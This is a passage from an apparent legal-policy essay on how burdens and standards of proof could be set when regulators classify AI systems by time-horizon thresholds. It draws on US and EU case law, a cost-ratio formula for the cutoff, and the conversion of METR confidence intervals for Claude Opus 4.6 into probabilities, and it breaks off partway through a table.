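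The rule about proposing an order can also determine who carries the burden. A regulator that opens a case to classify a system as above the threshold is proposing the order. If the law instead bans a class of systems until each developer obtains clearance, the developer is probably proposing the order. A drafter could therefore shift the burden by accident when designing the procedure.

These defaults cover only formal hearings. Deportation cases, for example, fell outside the Act's hearing rules, and the Court had itself set a stricter standard for them. A clause that lets an agency classify AI systems without a formal hearing should therefore state the standard of proof.

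### What a court checks afterwards

A court that hears an appeal against an agency's decision applies a separate standard of review, which is usually easier to meet, rather than applying the standard of proof afresh. The two are easy to confuse because "substantial evidence" appears in the rules for both. In the rules for formal hearings, the phrase means a preponderance of the evidence, as *Steadman* held. On appeal, it means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, and the court does not reweigh the evidence.

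Suppose an agency measures a system at 9 hours, hears both sides and concludes there is a 55% chance that its true horizon is above the 8-hour threshold. That finding meets the preponderance standard. A court would probably uphold it, but might also have upheld the opposite finding on the same record. The first decision therefore matters most, because a developer or regulator who narrowly loses on the facts has little chance on appeal.

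When an agency acts without a formal hearing, courts usually ask whether its decision was arbitrary and capricious. In *Ethyl*, the lead additives case, the D.C. Circuit described this test as highly deferential, requiring only that the agency have a rational basis. Judges must still make a "searching and careful" inquiry into the facts and understand the technical evidence well enough to see what the agency relied on and what it left out.

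The court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by five votes to four. The dissenting opinions' main criticisms included EPA's choice of studies and its failure to explain that choice. One study EPA passed over had tested 1,935 people in seven cities and found raised blood lead levels in at most three. An AI regulator would invite the same criticism if it relied on METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 without mentioning that the private tasks alone gave 7 hours 11 minutes. It could still prefer the higher figure, but it would have to explain why.

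The majority in *Ethyl* also deferred to EPA's reading of the statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. If Congress left "time horizon" undefined, judges could reject the agency's definition while still deferring to its measurements.

### Does a regulator need 95% certainty?

The companies in *Ethyl* argued that EPA could act only on proven scientific fact. The D.C. Circuit answered in a footnote that scientists typically accept a result as established only if the probability of error is below 5%, while ordinary civil cases require "only 51% certainty". The court reasoned that agencies have at least the fact-finding powers of a jury, so they are not limited to "95% certainties".

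The footnote treats a scientist's 5% error rate as 95% certainty that a fact is true, which confuses confidence with probability. The footnote is still right that a US court will not require 95% confidence from a regulator merely because the evidence is scientific.

*Ethyl* gives an AI regulator less freedom than it gave EPA. EPA was making a general rule about future harm, and the court made exceptions for tasks that are "peculiarly factual" and for laws in which Congress demands a more rigorous finding. Whether one system's horizon exceeds 8 hours is a much more factual question than whether lead from cars endangers public health. A regulator could cite the case to resist a demand for 95% certainty, but it should not expect to classify a system as above the line on a well-founded suspicion alone.

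EPA also had good reasons for lacking better evidence. People absorb lead from food and paint as well as from the air, researchers could not find an unexposed comparison group, and they could not ethically give people high doses. Cars had been emitting lead at that rate for no more than 15 to 20 years, so nobody could yet observe the effects of lifetime exposure. An agency regulating AI can often get better evidence within months by commissioning more tasks. A court might reasonably ask why it had not done so, unless the system was so capable that nobody had suitable tasks ready.

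### The standards in numbers

American courts could in theory recognise any number of standards of proof, but they have settled on three, as Clermont observes in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*. Judges express these standards in words, and several researchers have asked what probabilities those words represent.

For *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, put a percentage on each standard:

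| Standard | Average answer | Standard deviation | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 points | 49% to 60% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 points | 63% to 84% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 points | 83% to 97% |

The judges were attending training conferences, not randomly sampled, but older surveys found similar averages. Federal judges surveyed by McCauliff in 1982 put preponderance at 56% and reasonable doubt at 90%. Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971) reported averages of 61% and 89% for judges. Jurors and students in the same research put preponderance at 73%, far above its legal meaning of anything over 50%. A statute that lets a panel of laypeople or engineers classify systems should therefore explain what preponderance means.

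The spread matters most for clear and convincing evidence. If the judges' answers follow a bell curve, a little over a third of them would consider that standard met at a 70% probability that a system is above the threshold, and about three-quarters would at 80%. Two officials could therefore agree completely about the measurements and still classify the system differently.

Writing a number into the law would reduce this variation. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews experiments that defined the three standards in different ways. When the definitions included a probability, verdicts for plaintiffs became rarer as the standard rose, but purely verbal definitions did not have the intended effect. One of the earlier experiments with mock jurors used probabilities of 51%, 71% and 91%.

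Many judges dislike expressing standards of proof as numerical probabilities. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1988 that such numbers were unlikely to help juries. Another judge called the search for a numerical version of reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold", in a robbery case that depended on a witness who had rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten. This objection is weaker for a time horizon, because the main evidence is already numerical and comes with an estimate of its error. Officials would still have to judge how far to trust that estimate.

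A drafter can use both words and a number, for example "clear and convincing evidence, meaning a probability of at least 75%". In research on climate reports, people understood risks most accurately when they saw the words and the numbers together. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but members of the public who read the phrase took it to mean between 65% and 75%.

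### EU law

The EU has no general set of graded standards of proof like the American one. National practice varies, as Sobotta (2019) notes in *The role of science in environmental adjudication*. German civil judges, for example, must reach a degree of conviction that silences doubt without completely excluding it, which is much stricter than preponderance of the evidence.

EU law tends to set the required strength of evidence separately for each procedure. An environmental group that asks an EU body to review one of its own decisions must raise "serious doubts" about the body's assessment, as ClientEarth explains in *EU internal review mechanism*. For the classification of medicines, the Court of Justice required scientific proof in *Hecht-Pharma* but did not specify the necessary probability.

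When a company challenges a complex technical finding, the EU courts look for a "manifest error of assessment" or a misuse of powers. A recent example is the dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025). EU chemicals law has separate categories for known, presumed and suspected carcinogens, depending on the strength of the evidence. The European Chemicals Agency's scientific committee recommended "suspected" instead, and the European Commission followed the committee.

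Suppliers and users of the pigment sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022. As Chambers' *Titanium dioxide* explains, the committee had relied mainly on one study and had not properly accounted for the density of the particles in it. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025, holding that judges may check whether an authority ignored something that could make its conclusion implausible. But it found that the General Court had gone too far by specifying the density the committee should have used, because judges may not replace an authority's technical judgment with their own.

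A developer could use the same argument if an EU agency classified its system as above an 8-hour threshold without considering that five public tasks had raised the estimate from 7 hours to 12. The court could annul the classification, but it could not adopt the 7-hour figure and declare the system below the threshold. The agency would have to reassess the evidence.

The courts do not always look this closely. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* (2011) criticised an earlier judgment, *Gowan*, for giving the European Commission too much freedom under the manifest-error test. If national authorities classified the systems, national courts would hear the challenges. According to slides from EUFJE, a forum of environmental judges, EU law does not require national courts to review such decisions more intensively than the EU's own courts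 would.

An AI law could also use graded classes, like the three carcinogen categories, instead of a single standard of proof. It could require extra testing and reporting for systems "suspected" of being above the line, and ban only those shown to be above it. The law would still have to define how much evidence each class requires.

### What to write in each system

In a US statute, one sentence can set both the burden and the standard: "A system counts as above the line unless its developer shows by clear and convincing evidence that it is below." The opposite rule would be "A system counts as below the line unless the agency shows by a preponderance of the evidence that it is above." The statute should also specify whether the agency decides after a hearing on the record, because that affects which default rules apply and how a court reviews the result. Drafters should avoid "substantial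 evidence" as a standard of proof because it has two meanings. If they want a 95% confidence test, they must set it out in full, because no American court would read one into the word "show".

An EU regulation needs more explanation. Terms such as "preponderance" and "clear and convincing" have no settled meaning in EU law, so the text should say in ordinary words how strong the evidence must be, preferably with a probability. After *Hecht-Pharma*, it also needs to state the default outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. The EU courts cannot correct the measurement themselves, but they can annul a decision that ignores a relevant factor, so the regulation should list the matters that the authority must address in its reasons, such as the choice of tasks, the error in human completion times and any conflicting estimates.

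## Choosing the standard from the costs of the two errors

US courts apply preponderance of the evidence when a statute names no standard. It suits disputes in which the two possible mistakes would be equally bad, but mistakes about AI systems may not be. Clearing a dangerous system could do far more damage than delaying a harmless one, while wrongly banning a useful product could do more harm than missing a report. Legislators who can estimate how much worse one mistake is than the other can calculate the standard of proof from that estimate.

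### Deriving the cutoff

Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that a system is above the line. Let M be the cost of a wrong clearance and R the cost of a wrong restriction. An official who clears the system is wrong with probability q, so clearing costs qM on average. An official who restricts it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so restricting costs (1 − q)R on average. Restricting is cheaper when

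(1 − q)R < qM

Adding qR to both sides gives R < q(R + M), so the official should restrict the system when

q > R / (R + M)

The fraction on the right is the cutoff. It falls as wrong clearance becomes more costly:

| Relative costs | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| M = R | 0.5 |
| M = 4R | 0.2 |
| M = 19R | 0.05 |

Suppose a wrong restriction costs $10 million, a wrong clearance costs $40 million, and the probability q that the system is above the threshold is 0.3. Clearing the system then has an expected cost of $12 million, and restricting it has an expected cost of $7 million. The official should restrict the system, even though it is probably below the threshold.

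The legal scholar John Kaplan proposed the same formula for criminal trials in 1968. Ligertwood explains in *The Uncertainty of Proof* that a jury that considers convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives 50%.

The right standard depends only on the ratio of the two errors' costs. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes in criminal cases make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and that multiplying both costs by the same number does not change the standard. To justify a strict standard, a developer therefore has to show that a wrong ban would be costly compared with a wrong clearance, not just that a ban would be costly.

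The cost of each error is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same system. If a system above the line would do $100 million of harm and $40 million of good, then M, the cost of leaving it unrestricted, is $60 million, because restricting it would have prevented the harm but also lost the good. If the good exceeds the harm, restriction is a mistake even if the system is certainly above the line. In that case, the legislature has set the line too low or chosen the wrong remedy.

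### Costs and counts of errors

The ratio of wrong restrictions to wrong clearances depends on the systems under review as well as the cutoff, so a cutoff of 0.05 need not produce 19 wrong restrictions for every wrong clearance. Suppose officials review 100 systems with a q of 0.04 and 10 with a q of 0.9. They clear the 100, of which about four are above the line, and restrict the 10, of which about one is below it. Wrong clearances outnumber wrong restrictions by about four to one, even though the cutoff is based on a wrong clearance being 19 times worse.

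A standard of proof does not by itself determine the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and lawyers have often mistakenly read this as requiring 91% certainty of guilt. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a 91% standard can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and how many defendants are guilty. Legislators therefore should not judge an AI statute by whether its errors come out in a chosen ratio.

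Making the two kinds of error equally likely is a different aim from making the fewest errors. *Apples and Oranges* (Kaye, 1987) gives the example of a court deciding whether a batch of computer chips came from a good machine or a bad one that produces twice as many batches. A test that was equally likely to misjudge good and bad batches was wrong in about 16% of cases. Choosing the more probable machine was wrong in about 14%. If both mistakes are equally serious, the second method is better because it makes fewer of them.

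Legislators should do this calculation, and the official who decides a case should not repeat it. Ligertwood imagines a jury applying the formula to a burglary suspect who has a bad record, no job and no family. Jurors who think a wrongful conviction would do such a person little harm might convict on slight evidence. An official free to set M and R in each case could similarly demand less proof against an unpopular company.

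In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe concluded that mathematical methods conflict too much with other important legal values for courts to use them generally. But in a passage quoted in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, he expects a lawmaker, rather than whoever decides the facts, to use a formula like Kaplan's.

### Burden and standard set one cutoff

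A developer who must prove "below" with 95% probability fails once q exceeds 0.05. A regulator who must prove "above" with 95% probability succeeds only when q exceeds 0.95. The burden and the standard therefore combine into a single cutoff, and each cutoff implies a view of the relative costs:

| Who must prove what | Official restricts when | Implied costs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: "below", at 95% | q > 0.05 | Wrong clearance is 19 times worse |
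| Developer: "below", at 75% | q > 0.25 | Wrong clearance is 3 times worse |
| Developer: "below", by a preponderance | q ≥ 0.5 | Equal |
| Regulator: "above", by a preponderance | q > 0.5 | Equal |
| Regulator: "above", at 75% | q > 0.75 | Wrong restriction is 3 times worse |
| Regulator: "above", at 95% | q > 0.95 | Wrong restriction is 19 times worse |

These percentages are probabilities that the system is above or below the threshold, and a 95% confidence interval does not give those probabilities. The 75% rows correspond roughly to the standard of clear and convincing evidence.

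The stricter the standard, the more it matters who bears the burden. At 95%, moving the burden from the regulator to the developer multiplies the implied value of M/R by 361 (19 × 19). At 75%, it multiplies the ratio by 9. Under preponderance, the burden matters only when the evidence is exactly balanced or there is none. A legislature that requires 95% because the subject is serious, and only then considers who bears the burden, therefore makes the larger choice last.

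A drafter can express the same cutoff with the burden on either party. For a cutoff of 0.2, the rule could require the developer to show an 80% probability that the system is below the threshold, or the regulator to show a 20% probability that it is above. But the three standards of proof that American courts recognise all require at least "more likely than not". To use one of them, the drafter has to put the burden on the developer for a cutoff well below 0.5 and on the regulator for a cutoff well above 0.5.

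### Reporting duties, safeguards and bans

The formula is easier to use if a measure costs about the same whether or not the system is above the line. Call that cost C, and call the harm that the measure prevents when the system is above the line B. Then R equals C, M equals B − C, and the cutoff becomes C/B. With invented figures for one system offered through its developer's servers, three measures could have very different cutoffs:

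| Measure | Added cost (C) | Added harm prevented if above the line (B) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the regulator | $200,000 | $2 million | 0.1 |
| Mandatory safeguards | $20 million | $80 million | 0.25 |
| Ban on release | $600 million | $800 million | 0.75 |

If q is 0.4, the developer has to report the system and install the safeguards but may still release it. The official needs only one estimate of q for all three decisions.

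The main drawbacks of a reporting duty are the staff time it takes and the risk that confidential information leaks. The benefit is early warning, which may let the regulator order a better test or prepare for an incident. A report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so B should be small if the agency has nobody to read it.

Additional safeguards require the developer to spend more on security and monitoring, and customers lose time when filters refuse harmless questions. In return, thieves are less likely to steal the model's weights, and criminals find the model harder to misuse. Some of that benefit may be permanent, because later safeguards cannot recover stolen weights.

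A ban deprives customers of the system's benefits and the developer of its profit. Customers lose less if they can switch to a similar product, but the ban also prevents less harm, because criminals can switch too. Kaplow's basic analysis assumes that a ban works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce, but a legislature should count only the harm its ban would actually prevent.

The ban's $800 million is the harm it would prevent beyond what the safeguards already prevent. Comparing the ban with no action would count benefits that a cheaper measure could provide, and so make the ban's cutoff too low.

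The way a developer releases a system can affect the cutoff as much as the choice of measure does. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a wrong clearance is permanent, and a ban might prevent $6 billion of harm instead of $800 million, which would lower the cutoff to 0.1. A temporary hold needs even less evidence, because a few weeks' delay costs little. For a hosted system, retesting soon shortens both wrong clearances and wrong restrictions, so the cutoff may hardly change.

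Other areas of law require stronger proof when more is at stake. Kaplow observes that an examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before granting a licence to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary one. In the Australian divorce case *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), Justice Dixon wrote that the seriousness of a finding's consequences affects whether the evidence is enough to prove it. Ligertwood describes how later Australian courts adopted this approach in civil cases. An AI statute can be more predictable if it names a standard of proof for each consequence, so that officials do not have to judge seriousness in each case.

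### Pricing a catastrophe

Every standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad a wrong restriction is compared with a wrong clearance, so legislators cannot avoid the comparison, even though many people will object that nobody can put a value on a catastrophe. If legislators make the regulator prove with 95% probability that a system is above the threshold, they are acting as though a wrong restriction were 19 times worse than a wrong clearance, whether or not they have discussed it.

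They also do not need to agree on an exact figure. If they agree only that wrong clearance is between 3 and 19 times worse than wrong restriction, the cutoff lies between 0.05 and 0.25. They can agree to restrict any system with a q above 0.25 and clear any below 0.05, and their disagreement affects only the systems in between.

The objection is stronger when estimates of the harm differ by a factor of a hundred. Suppose a ban costs $50 million and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If a system above the line has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and a ban would remove that chance, the ban prevents $100 million of harm on average and the cutoff is 0.5. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the cutoff is 0.05. If it is 1 in a million, the ban costs more than it prevents even when the system is certainly above the line. We can't tell from existing data which of these probabilities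 is right, so the choice of standard will depend heavily on legislators' judgment about the danger.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, used US data on the burden of disease to weigh approving an ineffective drug against rejecting an effective one. Drug trials usually limit the chance of a false positive to 2.5%. The limit with the lowest expected cost was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, a deadly disease assumed to have no existing therapy, and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. These limits are error rates of a test, not values of q, but they show how much the best standard can change with the costs of the two errors. An AI regulator has no comparable record of harms from systems above a given time horizon on which to base such a calculation.

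Some estimates of M are too large for the formula to be useful. If wrong clearance were a million times worse than wrong restriction, the cutoff would be about one in a million. No test could give that much assurance about a system measured at 5 hours, or perhaps even one measured at 1 hour. A legislature that believes such an estimate should consider openly banning a wider class of systems, because a standard of proof that almost nobody can meet would have the same effect.

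### Harm near the line

The formula uses one value of M for every system above the line, but danger does not jump at 8 hours. A system with an 8.1-hour horizon is hardly more dangerous than one with a 7.9-hour horizon, so missing it does little harm. If the legislature set the line where restriction starts to do more good than harm, wrongly restricting the 7.9-hour system does little net harm either. The serious mistakes involve systems whose true horizons are far from the line.

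Two systems with the same q can therefore require different decisions. Suppose evaluators have measured one system precisely, and its horizon is almost certainly between 7 and 8.5 hours. Either mistake would cost about $1 million, so the cutoff is 0.5. They know much less about another system, whose horizon might be 5 hours or 30. Wrongly restricting it would cost $10 million and wrongly clearing it would cost $40 million, so its cutoff is 0.2. If q is 0.3 for both, the official should clear the first system and restrict the second.

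Kaplow notes in a footnote that if the amount of harm varies with the strength of the evidence, the calculation should use the harm expected at that strength. The adjustment matters here because METR's intervals are lopsided, so a wrongly cleared system can be much further above the threshold than a wrongly restricted system is below it.

A statute could address this by adding a second test at a longer horizon. Officials might restrict a system if its time horizon is more likely than not above 8 hours, or if there is at least a 10% chance that it is above 16 hours. The second test would catch poorly measured systems that might be very capable, provided the task suite can distinguish between systems at that horizon. A simpler alternative is to set the standard using the average harm from systems above the threshold and accept some serious mistakes.

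If the threshold already includes a safety margin, missing a system just above it often does little harm, so M is smaller and the cutoff should be higher.

### Effects on behaviour

Kaplow argues more broadly that the strength of evidence a law requires should depend on how the requirement changes people's behaviour. When a court imposes fines or damages for something already done, a lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless acts that might look harmful. The best standard depends on the size of these two effects, and the probability that a particular defendant is guilty measures neither. Weak evidence may be enough if the harmful acts are very damaging and easy to deter and few harmless acts would be discouraged.

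This argument applies directly to fines for having released a system above the line. Classification before release is closer to a driving licence, a drug approval or permission for a merger, which Kaplow analyses separately because the decision controls future conduct. For these decisions, he multiplies the number of harmful applicants by the chance that a harmful applicant produces evidence exactly at the threshold and by the net gain from stopping one. He then does the same for harmless applicants, using the benefit lost from stopping one. The numbers and chances together give the odds that an applicant with that evidence is harmful, so setting the two products equal gives qM = (1 − q)R, the same cutoff as before.

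Licensing still affects earlier decisions. Kaplow gives the example of drug companies, whose research depends partly on their prospects of approval, and recommends weighing both kinds of effect. Under a cutoff of 0.05, an AI developer might abandon a useful 6-hour system because it would be hard to clear. The developer would never apply, so a count of wrong restrictions would not include the loss. The same cutoff might discourage developers from training systems above the line, which would be a benefit. The standard of proof also affects how much developers spend on testing.

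Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, argue that Kaplow's approach would require impossible amounts of information. Trespass, for example, includes crossing a field, parking there and dumping toxic waste, each with different harms and benefits. Lawmakers would have to estimate these for every variety and then predict how people would respond to the new standards. This is a serious problem for a whole legal system, but a time-horizon statute needs only a few cost ratios for a few measures. Predicting the response remains hard, because developers may design systems to fall just below the threshold.

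Allen and Stein also argue that Kaplow's thresholds do not account for how common harmful acts are. That criticism does not apply to his analysis of licensing, where he includes the numbers of harmful and harmless applicants and warns that omitting them would be damaging.

### Explanations instead of probabilities

A more basic objection is that courts do not decide cases by calculating q. Allen and Stein argue that judges and jurors compare the parties' accounts and choose the one that best explains the evidence. They cite a study of deliberations in 50 civil cases, in which jurors tried to construct plausible accounts of what had happened.

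Allen and Stein support this view with a well-known puzzle. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, there is a 50.1% probability that this person did not pay, yet it would be absurd to hold the person liable on that evidence alone. Kaye argues instead that the organisers could easily have obtained better evidence, and that their failure to do so should count against them. Both views count against a regulator that classifies an AI system from the general trend in time horizons when it could have ordered a test.

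Comparing explanations can give the wrong answer about a number, however. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that a system's horizon is 7 hours, a 30% chance that it is 9 and a 30% chance that it is 12. The most likely explanation is 7 hours, so an official who relied on it would clear the system, even though there is a 60% chance that the system is above the 8-hour line.

Edward Cheng's *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013) tries to reconcile the two approaches by treating preponderance as a comparison between the probabilities of the parties' accounts. If the accounts are "above" and "below", one of them must be true, so the more probable one has a probability over one half and the method agrees with the 0.5 cutoff. It can fail if each party instead defends a particular figure, as the 7-hour example shows.

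Allen and Stein accept that some legal rules depend on mathematical probability by design, such as those that compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. A legislature can make a time-horizon clause one of these rules by writing the cutoff into it. Officials would still have to compare explanations for the evidence. If a system failed most of its long tasks, they would have to decide whether it lacked the ability or the scaffold kept crashing, and their answer would affect their estimate of q.

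The clause should also specify whether the cutoff applies to each fact separately or to all of them together. Suppose the regulator must prove that the tested model is the version on sale and that its horizon is above 8 hours. If each fact has a 70% probability and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. The regulator would meet a preponderance standard for each fact but fail it for the combination. Allen and Stein regard this result as a reason to avoid mathematical probability in court. A drafter can prevent the dispute by stating whether the standard applies to each fact or to the whole finding that triggers the restriction. The cost calculation holds only if the standard applies to the whole finding.

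## Turning a legal standard into a statistical test

An official has to compare q, the probability that a system is above the line, with a cutoff, but laboratory reports do not give q. METR publishes an estimate and a 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct interval, so it is not on the same scale as the legal standards, which describe how probable a fact must be: just over 50% for preponderance and about 75% for clear and convincing evidence. A 95% confidence test can demand more than preponderance or less, depending on the case.

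### Cohen's proposal and Kaye's reply

In 1985 the law professor Neil Cohen proposed building confidence intervals into the burden of proof because he was worried about thin evidence. If a coin lands heads 6 times in 10, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.6. The estimate is the same after 600,000 heads in a million tosses, but it deserves far more trust. Under Cohen's proposal, a party would win only if the whole interval around the probability of its claim was above the legal threshold.

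One of Cohen's examples was a lawsuit over a computer chip. A company mails a customer a chip picked at random from a batch of 1,000. The chip never arrives, and the company can collect the price only if the chip worked. The company inspects a random sample of 100 chips from the batch and finds that 51 work. The best estimate of the chance that the lost chip worked is 51%, just enough to meet the preponderance standard. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.51 × 0.49 / 100), or about 0.05, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.51 − 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.428. Because 0.428 is below 0.5, Cohen concluded that the company should lose.

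Kaye replied in 1987 that this confuses two things. The bound concerns the share of working chips in the batch. If inspectors drew many samples of 100 and calculated a bound from each, about 95% of the bounds would be below the true share. The calculation does not give the probability that the share is above one half, or that the lost chip worked. Those probabilities also depend on what was known about such batches before testing.

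Cohen illustrates the same difference with a coin that lands heads 26,000 times in 50,000 tosses. Its estimated chance of heads is 52%, with an interval from 51.6% to 52.4%. The coin is almost certainly biased, though only slightly, so the probability that it is biased is much higher than 52%.

Kaye shared the concern about thin evidence but thought a wide interval was mainly a reason to consider gathering more. An AI regulator could follow this advice by ordering more tests before it applies the burden of proof. For a time horizon, the width of the interval also affects q directly. If two systems both have a measured horizon of 12 hours, the probability of being above 8 hours is closer to one half for the system with the wider interval.

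### Three tests on the same chips

Kaye compared three possible rules using an example in which an ordinary machine makes twice as many batches of chips as a better one. Half the chips from the ordinary machine work, and 60% of those from the better machine do. The court has a sample of 100 chips.

| Test | Working chips needed | Wrong if the ordinary machine made them | Wrong if the better machine made them | Wrong overall |
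|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 58 | 5% | 34% | 15% |
| Equalised errors | About 55 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| More probable than not | 57 | 8% | 27% | 14% |

The 5% test is equivalent to requiring a one-sided 95% interval to lie entirely above one half. The figure of 58 comes from an approximation, and an exact calculation requires 59. The test limits how often the court credits the better machine by mistake, but not how often it makes the opposite mistake. Cohen preferred the equalised test because it treats the two sides alike. Choosing the more probable machine minimises the total number of mistakes.

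Only the last of these tests takes account of how many batches each machine makes. It uses Bayes' theorem:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. The better machine is 2.2 times as likely as the other to produce a sample with 57 working chips. The odds before the test were 1 to 2, and multiplying them by 2.2 gives 1.1 to 1, or a probability of about 53%. The claim therefore meets the preponderance standard, but it fails the 5% test.

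Now suppose the ordinary machine makes 20 times as many batches as the better one. A sample with 58 working chips still passes the 5% test, and a batch from the better machine is 3.3 times as likely to yield one. But the odds that the sample came from the better machine are now only 3.3 to 20, a probability of 14%, so the claim accepted at "95% confidence" is probably false.

An AI test can rule out a rate of harmful responses with 95% confidence and still leave more than a 5% probability that the rate is correct. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 299 prompts. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would have a 22% chance of the same clean result. An official who considered the two rates equally likely before the test would therefore, after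 a clean result, be left with an 18% probability that the rate was 1%.

The mix of systems that developers submit matters for the same reason. Suppose a test wrongly clears 5% of systems above the line and correctly clears 60% of those below it. If 10% of submitted systems are above the line, about 1% of the cleared systems will be above it, but if 90% are, that share rises to about 43%. Kaye describes a similar problem with lie detectors. A psychologist had claimed 77% to 92% "confidence" in them, meaning the probability that a suspect who failed the test was lying. That probability depends on how many of the tested suspects lie, as well as on how good the machine is.

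### The same arithmetic with 8-hour tasks

An agency could apply the chip calculation to time horizons almost unchanged. Suppose it has 100 different tasks that each take a skilled human 8 hours, and a system attempts each one once. The system's horizon for this kind of work is above 8 hours if its true success rate on such tasks is above 50%. With an exact one-sided 5% test, the regulator can show that the horizon is above 8 hours if the system passes at least 59 tasks, and the developer can show that it is below 8 hours if the system passes at most 41. If the system passes between 42 and 58, neither side can meet the standard.

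The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts success on 56% of attempts at 8-hour tasks, which is inside the undecided zone. To have an 80% chance of proving with 95% confidence that a system with a true rate of 56% is above 50%, the regulator would need about 430 tasks. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer. METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths because shorter and longer tasks also provide some information, so 430 is a rough guide to the number needed when a system is this close to the threshold.

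### One-sided bounds

A two-sided 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. A developer who has to show that a system is below the threshold needs only the upper end of the interval, and a regulator who has to show that it is above needs only the lower end. Requiring the whole 95% interval to be on one side of the threshold is therefore a one-sided test at 97.5% confidence.

If legislators want 95% confidence, they should ask for a one-sided 95% bound, which is the same as one end of a two-sided 90% interval. For Opus 4.6, the published two-sided 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, while the one-sided 95% bounds are about 6 and 50 hours. If the threshold were 60 hours, Anthropic would pass a test that used the one-sided upper bound but fail one that used the upper end of the published interval, although a careless drafter might call both "95% confidence".

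The new bounds of 50 and 6 hours are reconstructed from the three published numbers. A laboratory that uses METR's method has thousands of resampled estimates and can read any bound directly from them. The agency should require the laboratory to publish those estimates, or at least the percentage of them above the threshold.

### From Opus 4.6's interval to a probability

An official can roughly estimate q from the published figures by treating each side of the interval as lognormal, meaning that it follows half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

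1. Take 12 hours as the median, so that the true horizon is equally likely to be above or below it.
2. A bell curve has 2.5% of its probability more than 1.96 standard deviations below the middle. The standard deviation on the lower side is therefore ln(12/5.3) / 1.96 = 0.417.
3. On the upper side it is ln(66/12) / 1.96 = 0.870. The upper side is about twice as wide.
4. For an 8-hour line, ln(12/8) = 0.405, which is 0.97 standard deviations below the median. The probability that the system is above the line is about 83%.
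5. For a 24-hour line, ln(24/12) = 0.693, which is 0.80 standard deviations above the median. The probability that the system is above the line is about 21%.

With the line at 8 hours, a regulator who has to show "above" therefore succeeds under preponderance and at 75% but fails at 95%. With the line at 24 hours, a developer who has to show "below" has a probability of 79%, so it also succeeds under preponderance and at 75% and fails at 95%. The same method gives the range of lines for which each side could prove its case:

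| Required probability | Regulator can show "above" for a line up to | Developer can show "below" for a line from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 75% | 9 hours | 22 hours |
| 95% | 6 hours | 50 hours |

The burden of proof determines Opus 4.6's classification for any threshold between 9 and 22 hours under a 75% standard of proof, and for any threshold between 6 and 50 hours under a 95% standard.

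The conversion assumes, among other things, that the published interval follows two half bell curves. It may not, and only the full set of resampled estimates would show how closely it does. The upper side is especially uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

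The interval also leaves out errors in the curve and in the human times, and correcting most of these would lower the estimate. If the agency used the estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes from METR's common-slope method, with the same proportional uncertainty, the probability that Opus 4.6's time horizon is above 8 hours would drop from 83% to about 54%. The agency would still meet a preponderance standard but no longer a 75% standard.

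Finally, the calculation treats a confidence interval as if it gave probabilities for the true horizon. This is reasonable only if, before the test, the official thought each doubling of the horizon equally likely, so that 4 to 8 hours was as likely as 8 to 16 or 16 to 32. Statisticians call this starting belief a flat prior on a logarithmic scale.

### Who chooses the prior

An official might reasonably have had a more specific expectation of Opus 4.6's horizon. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, came out two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about 5 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, Opus 4.6's would be about 7.5 hours. The table shows the results of combining this prediction with the published measurement. In the second row, the official is 95% sure the prediction is right to within a factor of 10, and in the third, to within a factor of 3.

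| Prior | Probability above 8 hours | Probability above 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 83% | 21% |
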